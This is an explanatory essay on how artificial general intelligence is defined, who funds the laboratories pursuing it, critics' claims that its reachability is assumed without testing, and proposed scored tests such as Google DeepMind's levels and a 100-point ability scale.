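# Is there evidence that artificial general intelligence can be reached, and does it justify the spending?

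## What artificial general intelligence is and who pays for the attempt

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, including jobs nobody prepared it for. A chess computer or a spam filter, by contrast, does only one job. Several companies are trying to build an AGI, and investors have given them hundreds of billions of dollars. Researchers have offered many definitions of AGI, and whether any existing system qualifies depends on which one is used.

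The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among computer scientists who thought their field had become too narrow. Their colleagues were building systems such as Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute explained in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that these researchers used the term to call for a return to the original aim of building broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, took the term as a slight on everyone else's work. She also points out that the narrow projects, including games, later helped advance the broader aim.

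The meaning has narrowed since then. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025), the idea at first covered physical jobs such as making coffee or fixing a car. As robotics lagged behind computing, most of the field came to use the term only for tasks a person can do at a computer.

### Two companies' definitions

The most often quoted definition of AGI comes from the charter that OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, published in April 2018. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) interpreted the charter as a plan to make machines smarter than people.

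In OpenAI's charter definition, "highly autonomous" rules out a tool that needs a person to steer every step. "Outperform" means that matching people is not enough, and "most" allows for some work at which people remain better. "Economically valuable work" means work people get paid for, so roofing and nursing count as much as accountancy. OpenAI did not specify in the charter whether to measure "most" by hours worked, wages or number of occupations.

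OpenAI has not always used this wording. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* defines AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", a definition that leaves out autonomy and the economy. The company may also be talking about AGI less. Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026) counts two mentions of AGI in the principles that OpenAI issued in April 2026, compared with twelve in the charter, but the article is unsigned and therefore weak evidence.

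Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, prefers another term. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, finds "AGI" imprecise and weighed down with science fiction and hype, and writes "powerful AI" instead. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay that he put on his own website in October 2024, described what he meant in some detail:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and can prove unsolved theorems or write difficult software from scratch.
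- It has the tools of a person who works remotely: text, sound, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet.
- It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and finish it alone, asking for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The machines that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed.
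- The copies can do unrelated jobs or work together as a team.

Amodei summarized Powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, and by the autumn Anthropic was using the term in its own documents. Reuters saw a draft of the prospectus, the document Anthropic would give investors before selling them shares. Anthropic wrote in the draft that Powerful AI, which it hopes to build, "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains", according to the Reuters story carried in The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*

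A machine can meet one of these definitions without meeting the other. A system that did most office, sales and administrative work better than people, and enough physical work through robots, could pass OpenAI's test but fail Amodei's if it never proved a new theorem. Amodei's description would roughly fit a system that could think like a great scientist but was clumsy with every robot it controlled. Whether that system passed the test in OpenAI's charter would depend on how much of the world's paid work is physical. Other researchers have proposed graded scales and scored tests, which have their own problems.

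### Training and compute

Amodei expects powerful AI to resemble today's large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, though he says its design might differ. To train such a model, engineers feed vast amounts of text to a program with billions of adjustable numbers, and a computer changes those numbers little by little to make the program better at predicting the next piece of text. The engineers then adjust the numbers further, using people's ratings of the model's answers and other rewards, so that the model follows instructions and behaves as the engineers want.

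The industry calls these stages pre-training and post-training. In a short explainer for the US Department of Energy, OpenAI (2023) described pre-training as "teaching the model intelligence". Pre-training directly improves prediction, and by calling this intelligence OpenAI assumes an answer to a question that is a large part of the dispute over AGI, which is whether enough prediction amounts to intelligence.

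All this adjusting takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Compute usually means the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, and by extension the chips that supply it. A company pays for compute when it trains a model and again every time somebody uses it. According to OpenAI (2015), engineers using deep learning, the underlying technique, design a structure that can take on many procedures depending on the data they feed it, instead of writing a new procedure by hand for each problem. Engineers still need good ideas, but machinery makes up so much of the budget because processing the data takes warehouses of specialised chips.

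### The three laboratories and their backers

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the stated aim of building general intelligence. Private investors, including Peter Thiel and Elon Musk, supplied millions of dollars in early funding. Google bought the company in 2014 for around half a billion dollars, according to newspaper reports. Google has paid for DeepMind's research since then, so outside investors have not had to put a separate price on its chances of success.

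OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit. Its founding announcement refers to "human-level AI" and does not use the term AGI. The founders wrote that early researchers had thought solving chess would lead to the secret of human-level intelligence, but the solution turned out to be a search through a huge number of moves, which was of little use for anything else. Because the field had surprised people so often, the founders thought it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach. They still expected researchers to keep reducing the limits of existing systems, in the extreme case until machines matched people on virtually every intellectual task.

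The donors were Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Musk, Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston, Thiel, Amazon Web Services, Infosys and YC Research. They pledged 1 billion dollars, of which the founders expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" in the next few years. But in 2018 OpenAI wrote in its charter that it anticipated "needing to marshal substantial resources". A year later it set up a new legal structure, OpenAI LP. Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *The OpenAI Mission* that the purpose was to raise more capital for the attempt to build safe AGI. Microsoft invested 1 billion dollars within months, and many billions followed.

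The new structure brought in investors, who expected a financial return, unlike the donors who had backed the non-profit. OpenAI had presented not needing one as a strength, but its goal now had to make commercial as well as scientific sense.

Anthropic started in 2021, when a group of researchers left OpenAI because they doubted it was on a path to develop AI safely. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's early fundraising at hundreds of millions of dollars. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the first round, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the second. Amazon and Google were also early investors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026). They invested billions and supplied the data centres on which Anthropic trains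 and runs its models.

The sums then grew about a thousandfold. By 30 June 2026 Anthropic had raised 141.1 billion dollars, most of which it still held in cash and short-term investments, according to the prospectus quoted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the newsletter writer thezvi. In November 2026 it sold shares to the public for the first time. WGCU reports that this sale and the private placements alongside it came to more than 107 billion dollars, a small part of which went to founders selling their own shares. The company has now raised close to 250 billion dollars in under six years.

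Money raised differs from a valuation, which is the price of a whole company implied by what a buyer pays, or offers to pay, for part of it. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) gives 1.25 trillion dollars as OpenAI's reported target in its latest funding round. That figure is a valuation, not an amount OpenAI has received.

Not all three companies are formally committed to building AGI. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the purpose in Anthropic's incorporation papers, registered in 2021, which is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for the improvement of humanity. The cover pages of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, also use the phrase "advanced AI". Anthropic could therefore serve its legal purpose without building anything like a country of geniuses. OpenAI has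 less flexibility because it wrote AGI into its mission and said in its charter that it would try to build it directly.

### Four senses of "reachable"

People who disagree about whether AGI is reachable often mean different things by the term. It has at least four senses, and evidence that AGI is reachable in one sense may be only weak evidence that it is reachable in another.

A goal is possible in principle if no law of nature forbids it. A crewed voyage to the nearest star is possible in this sense, although nobody knows how to build the ship. The scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI research got its name, made this kind of claim about machine intelligence and called it a "conjecture". Brockman and Sutskever open their case for OpenAI's mission with that passage from the workshop proposal.

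A goal can be attainable in the sense that a method for reaching it is known, even if the method is impractical. In 1980, for example, physicists in California used a particle accelerator to turn bismuth into gold, but in amounts too tiny to be useful to a jeweller. People disagree about whether a method for reaching AGI is known. Arseny Moskvichev, a machine learning engineer, told Science News that because the goal is so poorly defined "there's also no roadmap for reaching it". Amodei's guess that powerful AI will look much like present models implies that most or all of the method is already known.

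A goal can be both attainable and affordable. Many coastal cities use desalinated seawater because its price fell enough for water companies to afford it. The same AI system can be affordable or unaffordable depending on how it is run. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could solve coloured-grid puzzles for about $30 each in an economical setting, by the estimate of the test's creator, François Chollet, and for about $3,000 each in a more expensive one. These prices change quickly, so any judgement about cost should include its date.

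Finally, a goal can be attainable by a stated date. The builders of London's Elizabeth line knew how to dig a railway and had the money, but they promised trains in December 2018 and didn't run the first one until May 2022. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that powerful AI might arrive within one to two years (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI gave no date in its charter and called the timeline uncertain.

The claim that AGI will exist by a given date requires the most to be true. For AGI to exist by 2028, it must be possible, somebody must find a method before then, and somebody must be able to pay for it. A proof that AGI is possible in principle would therefore not show whether it will exist by 2028. A missed date counts against the forecast, but it counts against the method only if the forecast really depended on that method.

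### Two senses of "speculative"

Critics also call the investment speculative, which can mean two things. The investment may rest on an unproven scientific claim. A company that funds the first trial of a new drug takes this kind of risk, even if the trial is cheap, because nobody yet knows whether the drug works. Or an investor may pay a price that only a future buyer or future profit could justify. Somebody who buys a flat in a housing boom for far more than the rent will ever cover takes no scientific risk, but may have paid too much.

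Money for AGI may be speculative in both senses, but the evidence for each is different. Around Anthropic's share sale, analysts and investors worried mostly about price, meaning whether the trillions going into data centres and chips would earn a return quickly enough. The Paypers reports that in early October 2026 prospective buyers thought Anthropic might fairly be worth as much as 2 trillion dollars, and that by November they were discussing 1.2 to 1.3 trillion. The article links the decline to a briefing on the company's finances and a sharp fall in technology shares, neither of which is evidence about whether anyone can build an AGI.

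Either charge could be right and the other wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI already sell chatbots and coding tools, and could repay their investors from those without reaching AGI. They could also reach AGI and still lose their investors' money, if rivals reached it at the same time and competition drove down prices, or if the investors had paid too much for their shares.

The complaint is that the laboratories raise and spend these sums on the assumption that AGI is reachable, without saying which sense of AGI they mean or testing whether the assumption is true.

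## The complaint that the goal is assumed to be reachable

No single critic makes the whole complaint. Researchers, campaigners and sociologists have each published parts of it, and together the parts form an argument with five premises:

1. The prospect of AGI is what justifies the spending to funders and the public.
2. The goal is too vague to test.
3. Nobody has shown that the goal can be reached.
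4. The organisations pursuing it do not run tests that could show it to be out of reach.
5. Spending on this scale needs such a test.

If all five are true, the laboratories owe a justification for their spending and have not given one. But the premises are in tension, because if AGI is too vague to test, critics cannot show that it is out of reach either, and it seems unfair to blame a laboratory for not running a test that nobody could design. The complaint is stronger if the laboratories could correct the vagueness by saying what sort of machine they mean and what result would change their minds. And if chatbots and coding tools alone would justify the spending, the first premise is false and the others matter much less.

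### AGI as a reason to spend

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that the prospect of AGI sustains investment. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" because a machine that could solve any problem would be worth almost any price, which makes costs that would stop an ordinary project look small. The institute's example is Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who dismissed worries about AI's effect on the climate. He argued that people are not set up to cooperate on climate change, so it is better to build the data centres and hope that AI solves it. Companies that sold earlier technical fixes had to explain how the fixes would work, but the institute thinks nobody has asked for such an explanation of AGI.

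The companies' public statements support part of this complaint. At the White House launch of the Stargate data-centre project in January 2025, Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investor SoftBank, told President Trump to expect AGI within his term, according to *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* (Hendrix, 2025). In April SoftBank led an investment of up to 40 billion dollars in OpenAI. So AGI was part of the pitch. It is harder to say how much investors would have paid without it, because OpenAI was also selling a popular product. The critics do not try to separate the appeal of AGI from the appeal of the product.

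Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, tries to explain how a promise like this can last for years. Ordinary hype gathers around a particular product and fades when the product disappoints. "Deep hype" is a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time. Nobody can check it in the present, so it can go on attracting money. The paper finds four uncertainties in the idea of AGI itself:

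- what AGI is
- what people would use it for
- when it will arrive
- how it would earn money.

Five more gaps concern AGI's effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. The industry fills these gaps with what Belsunces Gonçalves calls sociotechnical fictions, imagined machines that people treat as real because scientists and engineers describe them.

Venture capital, the business of buying stakes in young and risky companies, fits this kind of promise well. According to the paper, venture capitalists speculate in four ways. They imagine industries that do not exist yet, fund companies that make no profit, bet on technology that nobody has built, and claim to be protecting humanity's future. The bets on unprofitable companies and unbuilt technology roughly match the two senses of "speculative" above. Each also encourages the other, because bold technical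 promises attract investors, who therefore encourage founders to make them.

The paper is a work of theory based on selected statements, and parts of it are weak. It suggests that predictions of AGI often shift with funding cycles, but it lists the predictions without comparing them with the dates of funding rounds. It also says that an open letter came six days after a Senate hearing, when the letter was dated 22 March 2023 and the hearing was on 16 May. Some of the promises it quotes are easy to check. Shane Legg of DeepMind gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028, and Son's deadline is the end of Trump's term in January 2029.

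### How a promise becomes a requirement

Sociologists had studied promises of this kind long before ChatGPT. Their field, the sociology of expectations, looks at how beliefs about a future technology affect what people do now. The Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente described in 1993 how a promise can turn into an obligation, roughly as follows:

1. Somebody says that a technology could do something valuable. Nobody has to act on this yet.
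2. Funders, companies or ministries find the promise plausible and put it on their agendas.
3. They give the people who made it money and time, and turn the promise into targets.
4. The researchers now have to meet the targets. Rivals have to respond too, because they cannot afford to be left behind if the promise comes true.
5. Early results, even partial ones, support a new promise, and the cycle starts again.

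Computer chips are a good example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a regular pace. Chipmakers planned their products around his prediction because each expected its competitors to keep up with it, and their suppliers had to build machines to match. The prediction held for decades partly because many companies worked to make it hold. In a 2006 review of the field, Mads Borup and colleagues made the general point that expectations help to bring a technology about by attracting money and giving separate groups a common plan.

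Once rivals feel they have to respond, they no longer need to ask whether the promise is true, only whether their competitors believe it. So a whole industry could come to assume that AGI is reachable without anyone having checked. The assumption could still be correct, as Moore's was for a long time.

A promise about a technology survives more easily when it is vague, a point on which Belsunces Gonçalves cites a 2013 study by van Lente and two colleagues. If a technology has many possible uses, its backers can switch to another use when one disappoints, so it recovers from failure more easily than a technology with a single narrow use.

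### The letter to the European Commission

A dispute in Brussels shows how a company's promise can enter public planning. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, which proposes the EU's budget, argued for a more flexible budget in her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025). Officials had designed the current budget in 2019 and 2020 and fixed 90% of it in advance. According to the text published by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, she used AI as an example of something they could not have planned for. They had expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year".

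After what critics call a lengthy process, the Commission disclosed that it had based this on statements by Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose companies sell AI systems, and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips. On 10 November the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, published an open letter of protest from 73 scientists, as MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reports. A week later the letter had more than 200 signatures, according to *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* by Shrishak and Birhane (2025), who both signed it.

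The opening of the letter, reproduced by the blogger peberanek (2025) in *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, dismisses the executives' claims as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". According to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*, the signatories also wrote that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. They asked von der Leyen to retract the statement, examine marketing claims about AI properly and seek impartial scientific evidence. They did not ask for her evidence because they already knew what it was.

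The Commission replied that it was not predicting human-level AI for the next year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. A spokesperson added that responsible planning meant "preparing for different scenarios", according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. This is sensible, but it is a weaker claim than von der Leyen made in the speech, where she said what she expected and when. She didn't need the prediction, since the possibility of a surprise was reason enough for a flexible budget.

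The signatories had good reason to object to the source. A chief executive's forecast about his own product is a reason to look for independent evidence, and the Commission apparently cited none. But his financial interest doesn't make the forecast false. The letter also concerned a date and "human reasoning", which is narrower than AGI, so even a full retraction would have left open whether anyone can build AGI.

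Elsewhere, the Commission has adopted the promise of AGI as a planning assumption. Shrishak and Birhane quote its AI Continent plan, which says the next generation of models is "expected to unlock a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence".

### Six traps in choosing a goal

The most detailed argument that the goal is too vague comes from Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. It is a position paper, which argues for a view instead of reporting an experiment, and was published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. Two of the sixteen authors work at Google. The paper describes six "traps" in choosing research goals that the authors think talk of AGI makes worse.

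The Illusion of Consensus is the trap of using a shared term as if everyone agreed on the goal behind it. "AGI" is now so familiar that researchers, journalists and companies can use it without noticing that they mean different things. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) gives the example of a conversation between the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI. At one point AGI meant doing "basically anything a human being could do behind a computer", only better. At another it meant "extraordinarily capable A.I. systems". Salvaggio thinks their final definition, systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs, would cover a pocket calculator.

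The authors do not object to disagreement about what AGI means. Researchers also disagree about what privacy and fairness mean, and the authors think this is healthy as long as everybody knows about it. They even excuse some supporters of AGI, including the Google DeepMind researchers who proposed a graded scale of it, for discussing the disagreements openly. The criticism therefore applies more to OpenAI, which has used more than one definition, than to Amodei, who has published a detailed one and repeated it.

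The trap called Supercharging Bad Science has most to do with testing, because a vague goal gives experimenters nothing definite to measure. A test has external validity if its score tracks the real-world thing it is supposed to measure, as a good driving test tracks safe driving. Nobody can check this for a test of general intelligence without first deciding what general intelligence is. The paper gives the example of researchers who treated a model's ability to link objects to their visual surroundings as evidence of "imagination", which may have little to do with what people mean by the word.

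Researchers also confuse engineering with science. Engineers want to know whether a system works, while scientists want to know whether it works for the reason they expected, so they have to say beforehand what result would count against their hypothesis. In Salvaggio's comparison, if a bridge bears the weight, the engineers have done their job, but nobody concludes that the bridge understands gravity. Similarly, a model's ability to write good sentences does not confirm the hypothesis that its builders are on their way to general intelligence.

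The last problem is that researchers present exploratory findings as if they confirmed a hypothesis. Suppose a team tries a new model on twenty tasks, finds that it does surprisingly well on one, and writes a paper as if the team had set out to test that one. Readers will mistake a lucky result for a successful prediction. A loosely defined goal makes this easier, since almost any success can pass for a step towards it.

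These faults are real, but they are not unique to AGI research. Borhane Blili-Hamelin, the paper's first author, told Hendrix that every problem in this part of the paper exists independently of AGI. The paper argues that AGI makes the problems worse because the term is vague, but it does not compare AGI research with other AI research to see whether its methods are worse.

A goal wins the Goal Lottery when people adopt it because of luck or incentives, without good scientific, engineering or social reasons. The authors build on Sara Hooker's argument that deep learning revived in the 2010s largely because chips that suited it had become widely available. They think something similar has happened with the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. "Economically valuable work" is a natural target for a company that has to make money, but they doubt that it suits a whole field. They make the same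 objection to chasing top scores on popular tests. High scores bring money and reputation, but they may be a poor guide to how a model performs in use, for example because it saw the questions during training.

A company's incentives explain why it chose a goal, but they aren't evidence of whether it can reach it. A drug company may look for a cure for profit, and the cure may still work. The authors also warn against putting everything into one approach, recalling that researchers neglected deep learning for decades while the industry bet on expert systems, programs that follow hand-written rules. But most experts had wrongly dismissed deep learning, and anyone who dismisses AGI because most experts doubt the current route to it could be making the same mistake.

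The other three traps concern the choices that a goal like AGI can hide or postpone. Researchers fall into Presuming Value-Neutrality when they treat a goal as purely technical even though it depends on political or ethical choices. Calling somebody intelligent, like calling somebody healthy, partly means saying which abilities are worth having. The authors think researchers who try to define a "universal intelligence" make this choice without admitting it.

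Generality Debt takes its name from technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that save work now but create more work later. A company that promises a machine for everything can put off deciding what the machine is for. Generality Debt lists eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do and the variety of data it accepts. It also cites Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's objection that engineers normally test a product under standard operating conditions, which is hard to do for a machine that is supposed to work in any environment.

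Normalized Exclusion means that the field keeps most people out of the choice of goals, including the communities that AI affects and experts in other subjects, such as the psychologists who have studied intelligence for generations. The price of compute also keeps out most universities, so few outsiders could repeat the companies' largest experiments to check the results. Salvaggio adds that students who think AGI is impossible will rarely train for a career in building it. He gives no figures, but if he is right, most of the people best placed to test whether AGI is possible already believe that it is.

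The authors make three recommendations:

- **Specificity.** Researchers should say exactly which scientific, engineering or social goal they are pursuing.
- **Pluralism.** The field should pursue many goals by many methods, and could spread its computing power more evenly among them.
- **Inclusion.** Users, experts from other fields, the workers who label data and the people whom AI affects should help to choose the goals.

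A laboratory could answer much of the complaint about vagueness by following the first recommendation alone.

### Who says that nobody has shown or tested it

The AI Now Institute writes that the companies offer little more than speculation about how far today's models are from AGI. It cites a survey in which most AI researchers doubted that scaling up current approaches would be enough, and scholars who make the stronger claim that large models can never be intelligent as people are. Both objections are about current approaches, and the letter to von der Leyen was about a predicted date, so a critic could accept all of this and still think that somebody will one day build an AGI by other means.

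Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist at the AI company Hugging Face who co-wrote the paper on the six traps, makes the plainest charge that the laboratories don't test their assumption. She told Hendrix that people pursuing AGI abandon the usual scientific practice of proposing and testing hypotheses because they believe they are working towards something inherently good. That is a sweeping claim, and neither she nor her co-authors support it by checking whether any experiments by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could have counted against the goal.

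Companies do cite some tests, such as FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. The AI Now Institute objects that these tests use closed questions with clear answers, and so show little about whether a machine could find a cure for cancer. The tests are also one-sided as evidence about AGI, because a high score encourages investors, but a company that gets a low one can always say that the next model will do better, unless it has said in advance what score would make it reconsider.

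Of the five premises, the one argued for least is that spending on this scale needs a test. Shrishak and Birhane come closest to defending it, on behalf of taxpayers. They point to the Commission's generative AI project, which will cost about 7 million euros over three years, and to the nearly 200 million euros the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft for cloud services between 2020 and 2024. But this money buys tools that officials can use today, so whether it is well spent doesn't depend on whether AGI is possible.

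Private investors mostly risk their own money, so anyone who wants them to wait for a test needs a further reason, such as the burden on other people. Shrishak and Birhane offer such a reason, noting that data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024 and that the EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

### First replies

Defenders of AGI can reply that a vague goal may still guide good research. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare intelligence to health, and doctors have made great progress without an agreed definition of health by choosing something definite to measure in each trial, such as blood pressure or five-year survival. A laboratory could likewise treat AGI as a general direction and break it down into smaller goals that it can fail to reach. This would justify keeping AGI as an inspiration, but it would not excuse a laboratory that never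 names the smaller goals or that counts every result as progress.

The paper considers a version of this reply, that better definitions could fix what is wrong with AGI as a goal, and concedes that this is possible. Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that he had been surprised by how many accounts of AGI he found thoughtful. The paper still rejects the reply for three reasons. First, people often like AGI because it gives the field one grand aim, which conflicts with having many specific ones. Second, the term attracts hype however carefully researchers define it. Third, if the field must have a single aim, the paper favors the benefit of human beings. The second objection is to the word "AGI", which Amodei has already replaced with "powerful AI" without obviously reducing the hype.

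Salvaggio answers the argument that AGI inspires ambitious science by saying that computer scientists have plenty of other ambitious problems to work on. He is probably right, but his argument, like many of the critics', is about what is worth doing rather than whether AGI can be reached. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues never claim that AGI is unreachable. Mitchell, who used to work on technology to assist people with disabilities, objects that AGI draws attention away from such work, and her objection would hold even if AGI were proven reachable.

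Salvaggio told Hendrix that democracy consists of people arguing about what to do, and that a machine that settled the argument for them would end democracy. Good evidence that AGI is reachable would therefore give him more reason to oppose the spending.

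## Stating the goal precisely enough to test

The second premise of the complaint is that AGI is too vague to test. To be testable, a goal needs a stated set of tasks, a pass mark, a judge, and a result that would count as failure. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine definitions of AGI or similar concepts, and one of them comes close to meeting all four requirements. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI system $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn the money into $1 million over several months. An accountant could judge the result, and a system that ended up with $90,000 would clearly have failed. But this is only one task, and a system might pass by trading shares well and be useless at everything else.

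The definition in OpenAI's charter has the opposite weakness, because it covers a huge range of paid work without a list of tasks, a pass mark or a judge. Since 2023, several groups have tried to write a definition that is both broad and precise.

### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues, who all worked at Google DeepMind, rate a system on two scales. Performance is how well it does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so only people fluent in English count when the task is writing English. Generality is the range of tasks on which it performs that well. There are five levels of performance above "No AI":

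- **Emerging:** equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- **Competent:** at least as good as the median skilled adult
- **Expert:** at least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults
- **Virtuoso:** at least as good as the 99th percentile
- **Superhuman:** better than everyone.

Each level has a narrow and a general version. "Levels of AGI" rates Deep Blue as a Virtuoso at chess alone and the ChatGPT of 2023 as "Emerging AGI". It treats "Competent AGI" as closest to what most people have meant by the term, and OpenAI's charter as describing something more like "Virtuoso AGI". Two researchers who say "AGI" could therefore mean machines two levels apart.

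It is easier to show that a system has not reached a level than to show that it has, because a tester can look for tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. A handful of failures is not enough, though, since a system may fail some tasks and still qualify. The authors did not list the tasks and declined to say what share a system must pass. They expected it to be very high but below 100%, because individual people cannot do everything either.

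Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed five levels of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). They objected that Morris and colleagues had treated generality as all or nothing, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). A machine that could do any office job but no scientific research would fit neither "narrow" nor "general" very well.

In March 2026 another Google DeepMind team described how such a test might be run. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They would keep the tasks private, so that no system could train on the answers, and have an outsider audit the results.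 A system that lagged behind people in even one faculty would not have matched the generality of human intelligence.

That is a clear statement of what would count as failure, and it came from one of the laboratories that critics accuse of avoiding such statements. But it is still only a plan. The team published profiles of three imaginary systems but no real ones, and said that existing tests had large gaps in areas such as learning and attention.

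### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) goes further and publishes scores. It defines an AGI as an AI with at least the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. The 33 authors include Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about language models, and Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, so the definition comes from both sides of the dispute.

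The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' classification of human mental abilities based on which test results tend to go together. Each of the ten abilities is worth ten points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
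| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities with few direct flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
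| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

This definition specifies tasks and a pass mark. Anyone can run the tests, because it provides descriptions and examples instead of a fixed exam. That makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, but two careful graders could give the same system different scores.

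The total also depends on how the points are combined. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. They warn that a system with 90 points but none for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that the total doesn't show. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore combines the ability scores using an adjustable exponent, on the grounds that a severe weakness in one ability usually impairs a person as a whole. The ordinary average of GPT-5's ten scores is 57%, but their geometric mean (the tenth root of their product) is zero because one of the scores is zero.

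### A profit target, then a panel

The definition of AGI with the most money at stake was in a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. Some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to last only until AGI arrived, so the companies needed a way to decide when it had. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2024 TechCrunch report that the companies had considered AGI to be an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit.

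Profit is easy to measure, but it is a poor test of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. A brilliant machine could also miss a profit target because competitors forced down its price or because the law barred it from hospitals and courtrooms. Morris and colleagues had already argued for judging a system by what it can do, whether or not anyone uses it.

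In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, the companies would also keep sharing revenue until the panel verified AGI. In a February 2026 statement quoted by Willison, OpenAI said that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged but did not give the definition there, and outsiders did not know what the panel would measure.

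The Decoder reported in April 2026 that Microsoft and OpenAI had dropped the AGI clause, so the panel never had to rule. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI pays it royalties through 2030. The companies said the new terms were clearer and more predictable. They may have had other commercial reasons, but both had good lawyers and a strong incentive to define AGI, and they chose fixed dates instead.

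### Which people the machine has to beat

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with a strong forecasting record, also needs a definition so that its forecasters all predict the same event. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) uses a demanding one: a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute asked its panel whether most panellists would agree that such a system existed, so the panel's majority opinion determines whether the definition has been met.

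The word "every" makes this definition hard to meet. A system that outdid nine out of ten lawyers, accountants and programmers would still fall short if it was a mediocre air traffic controller. The comparison with professionals also raises the standard. Most adults cannot translate a Portuguese contract into English, so almost any translation program beats the median adult, but beating nine out of ten professional translators is much harder. Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* defends comparisons with specialists because employers do not hire people at random.

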